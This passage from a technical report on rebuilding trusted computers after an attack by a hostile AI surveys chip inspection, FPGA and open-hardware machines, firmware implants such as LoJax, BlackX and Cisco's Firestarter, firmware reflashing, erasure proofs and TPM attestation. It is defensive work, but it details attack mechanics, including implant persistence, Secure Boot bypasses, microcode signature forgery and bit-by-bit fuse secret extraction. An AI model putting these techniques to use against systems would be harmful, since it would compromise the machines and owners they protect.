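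Electron microscopy also destroys the chip, but defenders can pick a few chips at random from a batch, examine those and use the rest. A factory prints the whole batch with the same masks, so an implant in the masks is in every chip. Examining the sample cannot detect a chip that somebody swaps later, so the batch needs the same guarded custody as the typewriters in Project Gunman. Ordinary pictures also would not show a change of dopants. Special microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

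### Looking through the back of a working chip

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American hardware designer, has developed a way to inspect the actual chip a person will use. Silicon is opaque to visible light but lets through infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,000 nm. Ordinary digital cameras can detect a little of this light with their infrared-blocking filter removed. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), Huang shone infrared light through the backs of chips already soldered to circuit boards and photographed the lowest layer of wiring. The method works only on chips whose packaging leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as is common in phones.

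His best picture had a resolution of about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for that wavelength. A typical gate at 28 nm is 0.8 micrometres tall, so the pictures show the size of a memory or the number of input and output circuits, but not individual gates. At that resolution, the A2 trigger, which measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, would fill about a dozen of the roughly 1.6 million pixels covering the whole chip.

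By early 2024 Huang had built a machine that photographs a whole chip in minutes. His bunniestudios blog post *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* reports that at 130 nm the machine has a reasonable chance of counting every gate. At 22 nm it can rule out hidden additions larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, the circuits that store one bit each. The 22 nm chip's rough back blurred the picture, and a polished back would give a better result.

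Huang wants to combine the pictures with a scan chain, a test circuit that links a chip's flip-flops in a line so that a tester can load known bits and read out what the gates do to them. A scan chain alone is easy to defeat, because an implant can include an unaltered copy of the circuit it replaced and use that copy during tests. But the copy and the logic that detects the test both take up space, and if the test is complicated enough, they need more gates than the chip could contain without the pictures revealing them.

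This is a sensible plan, but nobody has proved how many gates a deception needs. Most chipmakers also keep their test patterns secret or disable the scan chain before sale. An implant that changes only dopants adds no gates for the camera to detect, so only the scan chain could catch it. In *IRIS*, the summary of his December 2024 talk, Huang claims only "supporting evidence" that a chip was built correctly.

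### Programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that its owner can turn into different circuits. Most of it is a grid of identical blocks, each with a small table that gives an output for every combination of inputs. Programmable switches connect the blocks. Loading a configuration file fills in the tables and sets the switches, and the chip then behaves as the circuit the file describes, such as a processor.

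Gabriel Somlo of Carnegie Mellon University used an FPGA to build a computer whose behaviour he could trace entirely to published source code. It runs Fedora, a full version of Linux, at 50 MHz with 512 MB of memory, while a modern laptop runs at several thousand MHz. The machine is so slow that Somlo had to raise the login time limit from 60 seconds to 200. *Fedora on Litex+RocketChip, Self-Hosting Demo* (Somlo, 2023) shows it installing the open-source tools that made its own configuration and using them to build a small test configuration for its own board. The recording lasts 4 hours and 45 minutes, and the hash of the finished file matches that of the file Somlo then loaded onto the board.

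The same tools can build the configuration of the whole computer, but that is a much larger job, which the recording does not show. Somlo also started from a ready-made copy of Fedora and compiled its kernel, the core of the operating system, on an emulated machine elsewhere. Defenders would have to get that initial software from a kit or build it from a binary seed.

The main security argument in *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer* (Somlo, 2019) is that the factory could make an FPGA stop working but could not make it work against its owner's interests while appearing normal. Anyone who wants to add an implant like A2 must find the flip-flop that holds the privilege bit. The layout file determines its location in an ordinary processor, but in an FPGA the owner's software places the bit, years after the chip left the factory. Johansson (2014),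 in *nasty attack vector to consider*, had already welcomed this idea on the mailing list of Cryptech, an open hardware project, and added that a way to check the output of the layout software would be nice.

Somlo's instructions give the layout software a random starting number, so that two builds of the same processor can put the bit in different places. The defenders must record that number so that a second team can reproduce the file and compare it.

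The main objection is that an FPGA also contains fixed logic, and the manufacturer knows where it is. Some of this logic loads the configuration file. An implant there could recognise a well-known processor design and alter it as it loads, much as Thompson's compiler altered the programs it compiled. Somlo's design is public, so an AI could prepare for it. Other fixed circuits carry data to and from the memory chips. An implant in one of those could detect a particular value and change the data that follows, whatever processor the owner had loaded.

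Tampering with memory traffic is much easier than recognising a processor whose parts are in random places. Recognising the processor takes more than matching a few bytes, and the extra logic might be large enough to stand out next to a regular grid. Somlo is right that the FPGA takes away the factory's easiest target, but his claim that only breakdowns remain is too strong. Owners can reduce the risk of memory tampering by having their own circuit encrypt everything before it leaves the grid for memory. They can also load the same processor into FPGAs from two manufacturers and compare the results.

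FPGAs also let the owner use hardware from before the attack without being limited to the processors of that time. A board sealed in a box since 2019 can run a processor designed last week. A recovery kit should contain several such boards.

Huang's Precursor is a smaller, handheld FPGA computer with a 100 MHz processor, 16 MB of working memory and its own operating system, Xous. Huang keeps his passwords and login keys on it. Building the configuration file for its FPGA normally requires closed software from the manufacturer, which makes Precursor a weaker choice than Somlo's machine at level 3. Precursor is also expensive, so Huang turned to chips of his own.

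### Open designs on old processes

A dedicated chip is faster and cheaper than an FPGA, but the factory sees the whole layout, so defenders lose Somlo's protection and must depend on inspection. They should choose a manufacturing process whose gates they can see, and publish the design so that many people can compare it with the finished chip.

Basilisk, a 64-bit processor designed at ETH Zurich, is the most ambitious example so far. It can run Linux, and its designers used only open-source tools to turn the source code into a layout. The German research institute IHP made it on a 130 nm process, and it runs at about 62 MHz at its normal voltage. At this size, Huang's machine might be able to count every gate if the back of the chip is bare and polished.

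Huang's own Baochip-1x is a 22 nm chip that runs at 350 MHz, with 2 MB of working memory and 4 MB of permanent storage. Its package leaves the back of the silicon bare for infrared inspection. He has published most of the design, except for some parts, including analogue circuits, that belong to other companies. Huang writes on bunniestudios that he chose 22 nm because it is fast enough for a chip that protects keys and offers the best value per transistor. The drawback is that inspectors can only set an upper limit on the number of hidden gates and cannot count them.

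To design a chip without signing a secrecy agreement, engineers need an open process design kit, which contains the factory's design rules and cell library. SkyWater and IHP have opened kits at 130 nm, and GlobalFoundries has opened one at 180 nm. Most small projects share a production run because a set of masks is too expensive for one team. This arrangement is fragile. When Efabless, which organised many of the shared runs at SkyWater, closed in 2025, designers had to move to other organisers.

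Production takes months, so chips ordered after an attack will not help in the first weeks. Defenders would do better to have a few thousand made now, image a sample and store the rest. If they must order afterwards, they should assume that the factory's computers are compromised and rely on comparing the chips with the layout file.

### Computers made of discrete logic

Some hobbyists build computers without a processor chip. Instead, they wire a processor together from simple logic chips, most of which contain only a few gates. The Gigatron uses about three dozen of these chips, runs at 6.25 MHz and has 32 KB of memory. Bill Buzbee's Magic-1 uses more than 200 and runs Minix, a small Unix-like operating system.

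A person can test these parts thoroughly. A chip that adds two 4-bit numbers and a carry has nine inputs, so a technician with switches and lights could test all 512 input combinations in an afternoon. An implant that counts events, as A2 does, could still pass this test. But the manufacturer cannot know whether a given adder will end up in a computer or a washing machine, and builders can mix parts from several manufacturers and decades. They can also attach a probe to any wire between the chips and watch the signal while the machine runs.

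The memory is the weak point because it has too many transistors to check with switches and lights. A typical 32 KB memory chip has about 1.6 million, six for each of its 262,144 bits. The builder can install two memory chips from different makers and add a circuit that stops the machine when their outputs differ.

Discrete-logic machines are too slow for most recovery work. A machine that runs at 4 MHz and needs 2,000 clock cycles to hash each byte would take a little over eight minutes to hash one megabyte, and about five years to hash the 330 gigabytes of a Debian snapshot. It could, however, check a binary seed of a few hundred bytes in under a second, or compare two short files that faster computers had produced.

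| Machine | Speed | Memory | What a person can check | Use in a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somlo's FPGA computer | 50 MHz | 512 MB | Source code of the processor and of the tools that build it; the FPGA's grid, by destroying samples | Compile software overnight; build configurations for other FPGAs |
| Precursor | 100 MHz | 16 MB | Source code of the processor and operating system | Hold keys and passwords; check signatures |
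| Basilisk | 62 MHz | Separate chips | Source code and layout; possibly the number of gates, by infrared | Run Linux for small servers and controllers |
| Baochip-1x | 350 MHz | 2 MB, plus 4 MB of storage | Most of the source code; the size of each block, by infrared | Hold keys; control simple equipment |
| Gigatron | 6.25 MHz | 32 KB | Every logic chip and every wire between chips | Check seeds and short files; compare the results of other machines |

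None of these machines could replace an office computer, much less train a machine-learning model. Somlo's machine is the most useful for starting a recovery because it can run compilers and build software for faster machines, although nobody has inspected the hardware of those faster machines.

### What defenders still have to trust at level 3

Electron-microscope pictures can show that a chip matches its layout file, but not that the layout is trustworthy. Dorschel and colleagues assume a trustworthy design, trustworthy design software and an adversary who only swaps cells. A level 3 intruder may have altered the design files before anyone made a reference copy. Defenders should therefore take the source from a dated archive and regenerate the layout with their own tools. This works for Basilisk, but not for the parts of Baochip-1x whose source is unpublished.

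Microscopes also contain computers, and a compromised one could replace the image of an altered cell with that of a clean one. Defenders therefore need instruments from before the attack, or two from unrelated makers. They can also test the inspectors by secretly changing a few cells in the reference layout, as Puschner's team did, and checking whether the inspectors report every change. Missed changes would indicate a faulty instrument or a careless team, but a perfect score would not rule out software that hides only the intruder's changes.

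Even if the instruments and the design have not been tampered with, defenders still have to trust the dopants, the fixed circuits in FPGAs and the insides of memory chips. Keeping the machine offline limits the damage an implant in these parts could do. Repeating the work on unrelated hardware, such as an FPGA from 2019 and a newly made open chip, can expose a wrong result, but only for jobs with one correct output. Comparing two machines will not expose a rigged random-number generator, because a secret key is supposed to be different every time. Defenders can produce the randomness for their first keys by rolling dice.

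## Removing implants from firmware

Somlo's FPGA computer can start a recovery, but most people will go back to ordinary computers whose chips left the factory before the attack. Those computers may have sound circuits but an implant in their firmware. Defenders can remove the implant without finding it if they can reach the chip that stores the firmware and have a known-good copy to write to it.

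### From the power button to the operating system

A server starts in roughly this order:

1. The management controller is already running. This is a small computer on the server's main board, with its own processor, firmware and usually its own network port, through which administrators can restart the server from elsewhere. It runs whenever the server is plugged in.
2. When someone presses the power button, the main processor begins executing UEFI code from a flash memory chip on the board. On most recent machines, a built-in security processor runs its own firmware first.
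3. The UEFI code sets up the memory and looks for drives, cards and a keyboard. Some cards store a driver of their own, which UEFI loads and runs.
4. UEFI reads a small boot partition on the disk and runs the boot loader it finds there. If Secure Boot is on, UEFI checks the loader's signature first.
5. The boot loader starts the kernel, which brings up the rest of the operating system. Some UEFI code stays in memory and can interrupt the operating system at any time.

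On most Linux machines, the firmware checks a small loader called a shim, which checks the main boot loader, which checks the kernel, according to The Hacker News' *11 Old Microsoft-Signed Linux UEFI Shims Could Let Attackers Bypass Secure Boot* (2026). Paulina points out in *Running Malware Below the OS* that these checks are useless if malicious code starts the chain.

Reinstalling the operating system replaces the kernel and usually the boot loader. It writes only to the disk, so it does not change the firmware in the UEFI chip, management controller, network cards, graphics cards or power supplies, or in the drive itself, which has its own processor. Fitting a new disk does not change the UEFI firmware either.

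### Implants that investigators have found

LoJax was an implant stored in the chip that holds a computer's UEFI firmware. Sednit, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, used a program that checked whether the chip's write protection was weak or badly configured, and if so wrote a malicious module to it. *LoJax*, a white paper from ESET, the Slovak security company that discovered the implant, reports that the module put LoJax's Windows software on the disk at start-up, so the implant could survive both a Windows reinstallation and a new drive. After finding the program that wrote the module, ESET searched reports from its own firmware scanner and found the module in a victim's machine.

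Kaspersky, a Russian security company, never worked out how a later UEFI implant called CosmicStrand reached its victims, who were mostly private individuals in China. Dark Reading's *Rare 'CosmicStrand' UEFI Rootkit Swings into Cybercrime Orbit* mentions unconfirmed reports that some people had gone online and bought hardware with the implant already installed.

In 2015 Kaspersky described a hard drive implant from the Equation Group, which outside researchers widely link to the NSA. The implant could rewrite the firmware of drives from about a dozen makers, survive formatting, and keep data in a hidden area of the disk. Kaspersky took apart the group's other software and found the module that rewrote the firmware. The company could not survey drives for rewritten firmware, because drives generally accept commands to write firmware but offer none to read it back.

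BlackLotus and its successor BlackX are stored on the boot partition, so they are not strictly firmware implants. BlackLotus went on sale in October 2022 for $5,000, and Maruccia's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit can defeat Secure Boot protection* reports ESET's finding that it worked on fully updated Windows 11. It comes with an old Microsoft boot loader that has a known flaw and a valid signature. UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2022 but left the old certificate valid, and that most administrators had to revoke it by hand. Few did, and in 2026 Kaspersky found BlackX, which uses the same flaw, in attacks on diplomatic institutions in Central Asia. CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» обнаружила кибератаки на диппредставительства в Центральной Азии* (2026) reports Kaspersky's statement that its own product stopped the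 attack when BlackX tried to disable it.

BlackX can survive a reinstallation that keeps the old boot partition, so defenders should erase the whole disk, though even that may not be enough. IlSoftware.it's *Windows aggiornato ma ancora vulnerabile* describes how BlackX adds the attacker's signing keys to the list that the shim accepts. The shim keeps that list in the motherboard's flash memory, so erasing the disk does not remove the keys.

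The most serious recent case involved Cisco's ASA firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation and the internet. Government agencies asked Cisco for help in May 2025. According to Cisco (2025), the attackers had been switching off logs, intercepting administrators' commands and crashing devices to prevent diagnosis. Cisco's engineers supplied software with extra detection features, studied recorded network traffic and extracted firmware from infected devices.

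*RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes an implant in a boot loader. The altered loader changed the kernel in memory, and the kernel then changed the program that handles remote logins. If a login request contained a code specific to that victim, the program ran the instructions that followed it. The implant survived restarts and firmware upgrades on device models from 2012, which don't check the signature of their early start-up code. NCSC published no hashes because every copy was different. Human attackers already build implants that a defender can't find by searching for a match to another victim's copy.

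*ED 25-03*, an emergency directive from CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies until the end of the next day to submit copies of the memory of every public-facing Cisco ASA firewall. If a copy showed an implant, the agency had to disconnect the firewall but leave it switched on. Agencies also generally had five days to retire models whose support was ending. Cisco issued an update that detected and removed the boot loader implant, and said with high confidence that upgrading would break the attack.

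The attackers had another implant, Firestarter, on newer models. It came to light in 2026 because CISA noticed suspicious connections from a firewall at a federal agency, according to CyberScoop. The intruders had got in before their victims installed the 2025 update, and the implant survived it. All the affected Firepower models had Secure Boot, and in 2025 Cisco had seen no implants on such devices. Cisco Talos, the company's research group, found that when the device received an order to restart, Firestarter copied itself to a file that looked like a log and added itself to a list of what to run at start-up. After the restart, it restored the original list and deleted its program file.

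Pulling out the power cord removes Firestarter, because the power fails without warning, before the implant can save itself. A sudden power cut can damage the disk, however, so Cisco recommends reinstalling all the device's software. It also recommends replacing all the device's passwords, certificates and keys. The two Cisco implants are strong evidence that the depth of a rebuild should depend on the access the intruder had, because customers who removed only the implant Cisco had described in 2025 could still have had the other one.

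### Rewriting the chips from outside

The usual way to update firmware is to run the manufacturer's updater on the machine, but an implant can interfere with the update. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described an implant in the management controllers of HP servers that blocked updates while reporting that they had succeeded. Defenders avoid the problem with an external programmer, a small device that connects a clean computer to the pins of a flash chip. The suspect machine stays off, so the implant cannot run.

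1. If investigators want a copy of the machine's memory, take it first. Then disconnect the mains cable and all batteries. This stops the management controller and clears implants that exist only in working memory.
2. Remove the drives and cards, and find every flash chip on the board. A server usually has at least two, one for UEFI and one for the management controller.
3. Check the chip's voltage, clip the programmer onto it and read the contents twice. If the two readings differ, the contact is bad. Some boards interfere with the reading, and a technician then has to unsolder the chip.
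4. Save the reading on the clean computer and compare it with a known-good image.
5. Erase the whole chip and write the known-good image to it.
6. Read the chip back and compare every byte.
7. Repeat this for every chip on the board before restoring power. On many servers the management controller can write to the UEFI chip, so an implant left in one could reinfect the other.
8. Clean or replace each card before putting it back, and fit a drive from the kit.

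In step 4, defenders must compare the code and the settings separately. The chip also stores serial numbers, network addresses and logs, so two clean machines of the same model will have different hashes. The manufacturer's update file often covers only part of the chip, so the best reference is a full reading from an identical machine sealed before the attack. If time is short, defenders can skip the comparison, since they will overwrite the chip anyway, but they should still read it back afterwards. During the Cisco emergency, CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* warned that several organisations believed they had updated their devices and had not.

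Restoring firmware from an old image also restores the flaws in that image. One such flaw, in the code that lets a machine start from a network, became public in 2026. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reports that researchers from Google and Anthropic found it and arranged to keep it private until January 2027, but the firmware maker AMI published the details early, along with a fix. While the machine waits for its start-up files, it copies incoming error messages into a 504-byte field without limiting their length, so an attacker can overwrite the memory beyond the field and run code. The attack code runs only once but could install something permanent, according to Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026). Each manufacturer still has to issue its own fix, which TechRadar reports could take months.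 Defenders should turn off network start-up on any machine whose firmware they have rewritten and start it from a disc.

The same chip holds the list of boot loaders that Secure Boot must reject, and an old image may contain an old list. ESET (2026) found 11 old loaders with valid Microsoft signatures that attackers could copy to almost any UEFI machine to bypass Secure Boot. Microsoft has revoked them, but a machine with a 2020 list would accept them again until somebody updated the list.

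The work is slow mainly because people have to open every machine. A chip programmer that reads 100 kilobytes a second takes a little under three minutes to read a 16-megabyte chip. If opening, cleaning and closing a computer takes half an hour, a technician can do 16 in a working day. At that rate, 100 technicians would have needed about six weeks to clean Maersk's 49,000 computers.

In a level 3 compromise, the flash chip itself may be an implant that returns one set of contents to the chip programmer and another to the processor. Replacing it by soldering on a blank chip from the recovery kit is an inexpensive fix.

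### Components to replace or disable

| Component | Can defenders rewrite it from outside? | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| UEFI chip | Usually | Replace the motherboard |
| Management controller | Often, because it has its own flash chip | Replace the board |
| Network and graphics cards | Sometimes | Replace the card |
| Hard drives and solid-state drives | Rarely, and few people could check the result | Replace the drive |
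| Keyboards, batteries and a laptop's power controller | Rarely, because the firmware is inside the controller chip | Use a replacement from the kit |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Depends on the model | Remove the card |
| Security processor | Only with code that the manufacturer has signed | Trust the manufacturer or use another kind of computer |

TechByte (2018) reported that ESET also advised LoJax victims to replace the motherboard if they could not rewrite the chip. Unplugging a management controller's network cable is a poor substitute for cleaning the controller, since many controllers can also use the server's main network port.

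Defenders can tolerate a suspect drive for storage if the computer encrypts and authenticates everything before writing it. The drive could still destroy the data or return an old version. Defenders shouldn't start a computer from such a drive, because the first code the computer reads from it cannot decrypt itself.

### Testing devices that have no chip to clip onto

Many meters, sensors and controllers run on a microcontroller, a single chip that holds both processor and memory. Some have a connector that lets a technician rewrite everything. For the others, researchers have tried to get evidence of whether the device is free of implants only by exchanging messages with it.

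Software-based attestation tests whether a device's memory contains what it should. A verifier sends the device a random number, and the device computes a checksum of its memory, reading it in an order that depends on the number. The verifier times the reply. An implant can keep a clean copy of whatever it displaced and read from that copy instead, but the extra step on each read should delay the reply. In 2009 Castelluccia and colleagues defeated several of these schemes. In one attack, the implant compressed the legitimate program to make room for itself and decompressed the program during the check.

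Secure erasure fills the device's memory with random data, which an implant cannot compress to make room for itself. The verifier needs no record of what the device contained before. Perito and Tsudik published the first such protocol in 2010. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's memory, and the device returns a keyed hash of that data, using the last bits it received as the key.

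Suppose a device has five memory cells that each hold one digit, plus a small scratchpad for arithmetic. The verifier sends 7, 2, 9 and 5, and then the key, 3. The device must return the remainder when it divides

7 × 3³ + 2 × 3² + 9 × 3 + 5 = 239

by 101, which is 37. If an implant occupies the third cell, the device has lost the 9. The ten possible digits give ten different answers, so it has one chance in ten of guessing the right one.

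The key has to come last. If the device had the key, 3, at the start, it could work out a running total on the scratchpad (7, then 7 × 3 + 2 = 23, then 23 × 3 + 9 = 78, and so on) and discard each digit after using it. The cells would then be free for an implant.

A real protocol uses a cryptographic hash function, and each missing bit halves the chance of a correct reply. A ten-byte implant displaces 80 bits, so a device that kept the implant would pass about once in 10^24 attempts.

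### What a proof of erasure assumes

The verifier must know the exact size of the memory. If the device has an undocumented extra kilobyte, the implant can move there during the test and return afterwards.

The erasing program also has to stay in the device, along with whatever loads the new software. It should be in memory that nobody can rewrite, or an implant could replace it. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports that the largest hash function alone took up nearly 25 kilobytes.

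The early protocols also assume that the device gets no outside help. Otherwise it could keep its implant, forward the random data to another machine and pass on that machine's answer. Putting the device in a metal box with one cable to the verifier largely prevents this, but takes time for each device. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) proposed timing the replies instead of isolating the device. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer from a distant helper would arrive late. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2024) gave the first protocols of this kind with a proven limit on the chance of cheating.

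Other researchers reduced the amount of data the verifier sends. In the 2011 protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, the verifier sends one short random number. The device uses it to compute a series of hashes, many of which depend on earlier ones, until they fill its memory. The verifier then asks for a few randomly chosen hashes. A device that has discarded some hashes must recompute them, which takes too long.

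Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers. These are the best times for erasing 8 kilobytes on the fastest of the three, over Bluetooth:

| Protocol | Share of the target memory erased | Does it tolerate outside help? | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik, 2010 | All, but without a formal proof | No | 23.2 |
| Dziembowski and colleagues, 2011 | All | No | 1.9 |
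| Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014 | 1/32 | No | 1.3 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2024, short random number | 90 per cent | Yes, from far away | 7.2 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2024, full random data | 90 per cent | Yes, from far away | 29.7 |

The 90 per cent figure is based on 71 timed questions, which limit the chance of successful cheating to one in 1,000. It leaves about 800 bytes unaccounted for. That gap is large enough to matter, because one stage of Firestarter fits into 512 bytes, though on a different kind of processor. Narrowing the gap to 1 per cent would take hundreds of timed questions.

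The timing also needs a connection with a steadier delay than Bluetooth's. If the delay varies by 10 milliseconds, a helper up to 1,500 kilometres away could answer without being noticed. After an attack by an AI that may control other devices in the same building, defenders should use the box and the cable, which also lets them choose the faster 2011 protocol.

These experiments measured speed and did not clean a whole device. On the smallest microcontroller, the researchers erased 2 of its 138 kilobytes, because erasing more risked overwriting the running program. A usable version would need separate engineering for each device model. That effort could be worthwhile for an electricity company with 50,000 identical meters, but hardly for a few servers, whose firmware can be rewritten in minutes with a clip and a hardware programmer.

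Proofs of erasure do not make suspect drives trustworthy. A solid-state drive has more memory than its labelled capacity, often several per cent more, because it uses spare blocks to replace worn ones. On a drive sold as one terabyte, an extra 7 per cent would be 70 gigabytes, and only the drive's own firmware controls what is stored there.

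## Hardware roots of trust when the manufacturer may be compromised

A computer can be infected again the day after its firmware is rewritten, and people cannot physically inspect every computer daily. Most computers therefore contain hardware that checks or records what runs at start-up. These checks begin from a root of trust, a component that people assume works correctly. The manufacturer usually supplies both that component and its secret keys, so an AI that has stolen the keys can defeat many of the checks without touching the machine.

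### Secure boot and measured boot

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes the two lists and two kinds of key that UEFI Secure Boot uses to make a PC run only code with an approved signature. One list names whose code may run, and the other names code that the firmware must refuse even if its signature is valid. Microsoft and the computer maker usually hold the keys that can change these lists. The platform key, which normally belongs to the computer maker, controls who holds those keys.

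UEFI does this checking, so altered UEFI code could skip it. On many Intel machines, Boot Guard first checks the start of the UEFI code. The computer maker burns the hash of a key list into fuses, hardware links that nobody can restore once blown. According to slides from UEFI DevCon (2025), a module signed by Intel runs before the firmware and starts a chain of signature checks that ends with the firmware's first block.

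Measured boot lets everything run and keeps a record. The record is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a small security chip or a protected program inside the processor. A TPM has 24 registers for the purpose, and software cannot write a value of its choice into the ones that record start-up. It can only ask the TPM to extend a register:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the measurement is the hash of the next piece of code, and || joins two values end to end. Suppose the firmware, boot loader and kernel have hashes F, L and K, and the register starts at R₀, which is all zeros.

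1. The first code to run hashes the firmware, extends the register to R₁ = H(R₀ || F), and starts the firmware.
2. The firmware hashes the boot loader, extends the register to R₂ = H(R₁ || L), and starts the loader.
3. The loader hashes the kernel, extends the register to R₃ = H(R₂ || K), and starts the kernel.

If an intruder has replaced the loader with one whose hash is L*, the register already contains H(R₁ || L*) when the bad loader begins to run. The loader can record a false hash for the kernel, but it cannot remove its own entry. Extending the register with the correct L only adds another entry after L*. To reach R₃, the loader would need a value x for which H(H(R₁ || L*) || x) equals R₃, and finding one would take about 2^256 attempts. Restarting the computer clears the register, but the firmware then measures the bad loader again.

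Nothing measures the first code that runs at start-up. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) points out that a TPM records only what the start-up code sends it. An implant in that first code could send the hash of the clean firmware, and every later entry would look normal. Defenders should therefore rewrite the firmware from outside the machine before they rely on the TPM's record.

### From the device to the checker

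A tampered operating system can display any register value it likes, so another computer, the checker, has to verify the record. *Peacock* (2026) and *TPMSpy* (2026) describe the main steps of this attestation:

1. The device sends a certificate for its endorsement key, an identity key whose private half stays in the TPM. The checker verifies the TPM manufacturer's signature on the certificate.
2. The TPM creates a separate attestation key. The checker encrypts a secret that only a TPM holding both keys will release, and a correct reply shows that they belong together.
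3. The checker sends a new random number.
4. The TPM signs that number and the register values with the attestation key. The result is called a quote.
5. The device sends the quote with a log of every measurement.
6. The checker verifies the signature and the number, recomputes the registers from the log, and compares each hash in the log with a list of known-good values.

The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old quote. The software that checks quotes can get this wrong. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports such a weakness in an open-source project.

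The sixth step has kept most organisations from using attestation. Unmitigated Risk argues that nobody built a system for distributing the correct values at scale, so a TPM could show which software had started but not whether it was good. Defenders rebuilding from known-good copies can work out the values themselves on a clean machine, because they chose the software.

A TPM can also seal a key, which means releasing it only when the TPM's registers hold particular values (*PRA-TLS*, 2026). If staff seal a disk's encryption key this way, a computer with a changed loader cannot unlock the disk. Sealing needs no network connection or manufacturer's certificate.

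Cloud companies use a related technique called confidential computing. The processor encrypts a customer's program in memory, to keep it secret even from the server's owner, and signs a report of what it loaded. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

### What depends on the manufacturer

| What the manufacturer controls | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Secure Boot keys | Approve its own boot loader |
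| Boot Guard private key | Sign altered firmware that the machine will accept |
| Key that signs endorsement certificates | Pass off an ordinary program as a genuine TPM |
| Secrets burned into each processor | Forge reports from that processor |
| Firmware that owners cannot read | Hide an implant where owners cannot look |
| Updates to firmware and microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions | Change how the hardware behaves after delivery |

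The secret burned into a chip may also exist outside it. heise online describes older documentation which says that Intel generates a root key for each SGX processor, burns it into the chip and stores a copy in a secure device. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes a central facility that generates such secrets and sends them to the factory in encrypted form. An AI that broke into these stores could learn the secrets of chips that people already own.

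This weakens the argument for using hardware from before the attack. A processor kept in a sealed box since 2019 still has unaltered circuits, but an AI could steal its key from the manufacturer's records in 2026. The processor could still compute correctly, but a remote verifier would have no reason to trust any report signed with its key.

### Keys that leaked and checks that failed

Several of computer makers' private Boot Guard keys have already leaked. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) lists three leaks. In October 2022 a public repository exposed five private Boot Guard keys and one key of another kind, which affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In April 2023 ransomware criminals stole four Boot Guard keys, used in 116 devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware updates from MSI. In 2025 the researchers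 found two more keys in a firmware update for Clevo computers and matched them to 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices. The makers can't easily withdraw any of these keys, because the matching hash is in the fuses.

The failure called PKfail was easier to repair, because the platform key is in rewritable memory and owners can replace it. In July 2024 the security company Binarly disclosed that hundreds of products used platform keys that the firmware supplier AMI had made for testing. Some were labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and the private half of one had leaked. Anyone with the private key could change the Secure Boot lists and approve an implant. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) gives a total of 813 products, and TechSpot reports that researchers later found such keys in voting machines, medical devices and cash machines.

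The 2025 EntrySign flaw made it possible to forge AMD microcode updates without stealing AMD's signing key. AMD signs a short digest of each update, and its processors computed that digest with CMAC, a function that is safe for this purpose only if its key is secret. Openwall's *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) quotes Google's finding that AMD had used an example key printed in a NIST publication, and kept using it until at least the Zen 4 generation. Anyone who knew the key could write different microcode with the same digest, and AMD's genuine signature would still match. The attack requires administrator rights and works on processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) says that a complete fix needs new firmware from the computer maker.

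Two attacks on confidential computing in autumn 2025 required physical access to the server. Researchers placed a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through. The first attack, WireTap, took under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment and produced a key for forging SGX reports that Intel's own software accepted, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

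In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did the same to newer servers, including fully updated Intel machines. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, so the researchers could build a dictionary of the values that the signing program used. By watching which ones appeared, they recovered a one-time number used in a signature, which let them compute the private key. Intel indicated that a microcode update could not change the encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix either, because the company does not claim to protect against physical attacks.

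In 2026 Shen and Qin, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors with software alone. They used a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 to run their own code on the built-in security processor. The secret is 256 bits long and is stored in fuses that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The hardware stops software from reading these fuses, but not from writing to them. An attacker can therefore recover the secret one bit at a time:

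1. Write a 1 to the bit and restart the server.
2. See whether the signing key that the processor derives from the secret has changed.
3. If it has, the bit was 0. If it hasn't, the bit was already 1.

After 256 restarts, every fuse contains a 1, but the attacker knows the original secret and can forge reports for any version of the firmware, including versions the server has never run. At three minutes per restart, the attack would take about 13 hours. It requires full control of the server's software and the ability to rewrite its firmware, so an intruder could carry it out remotely.

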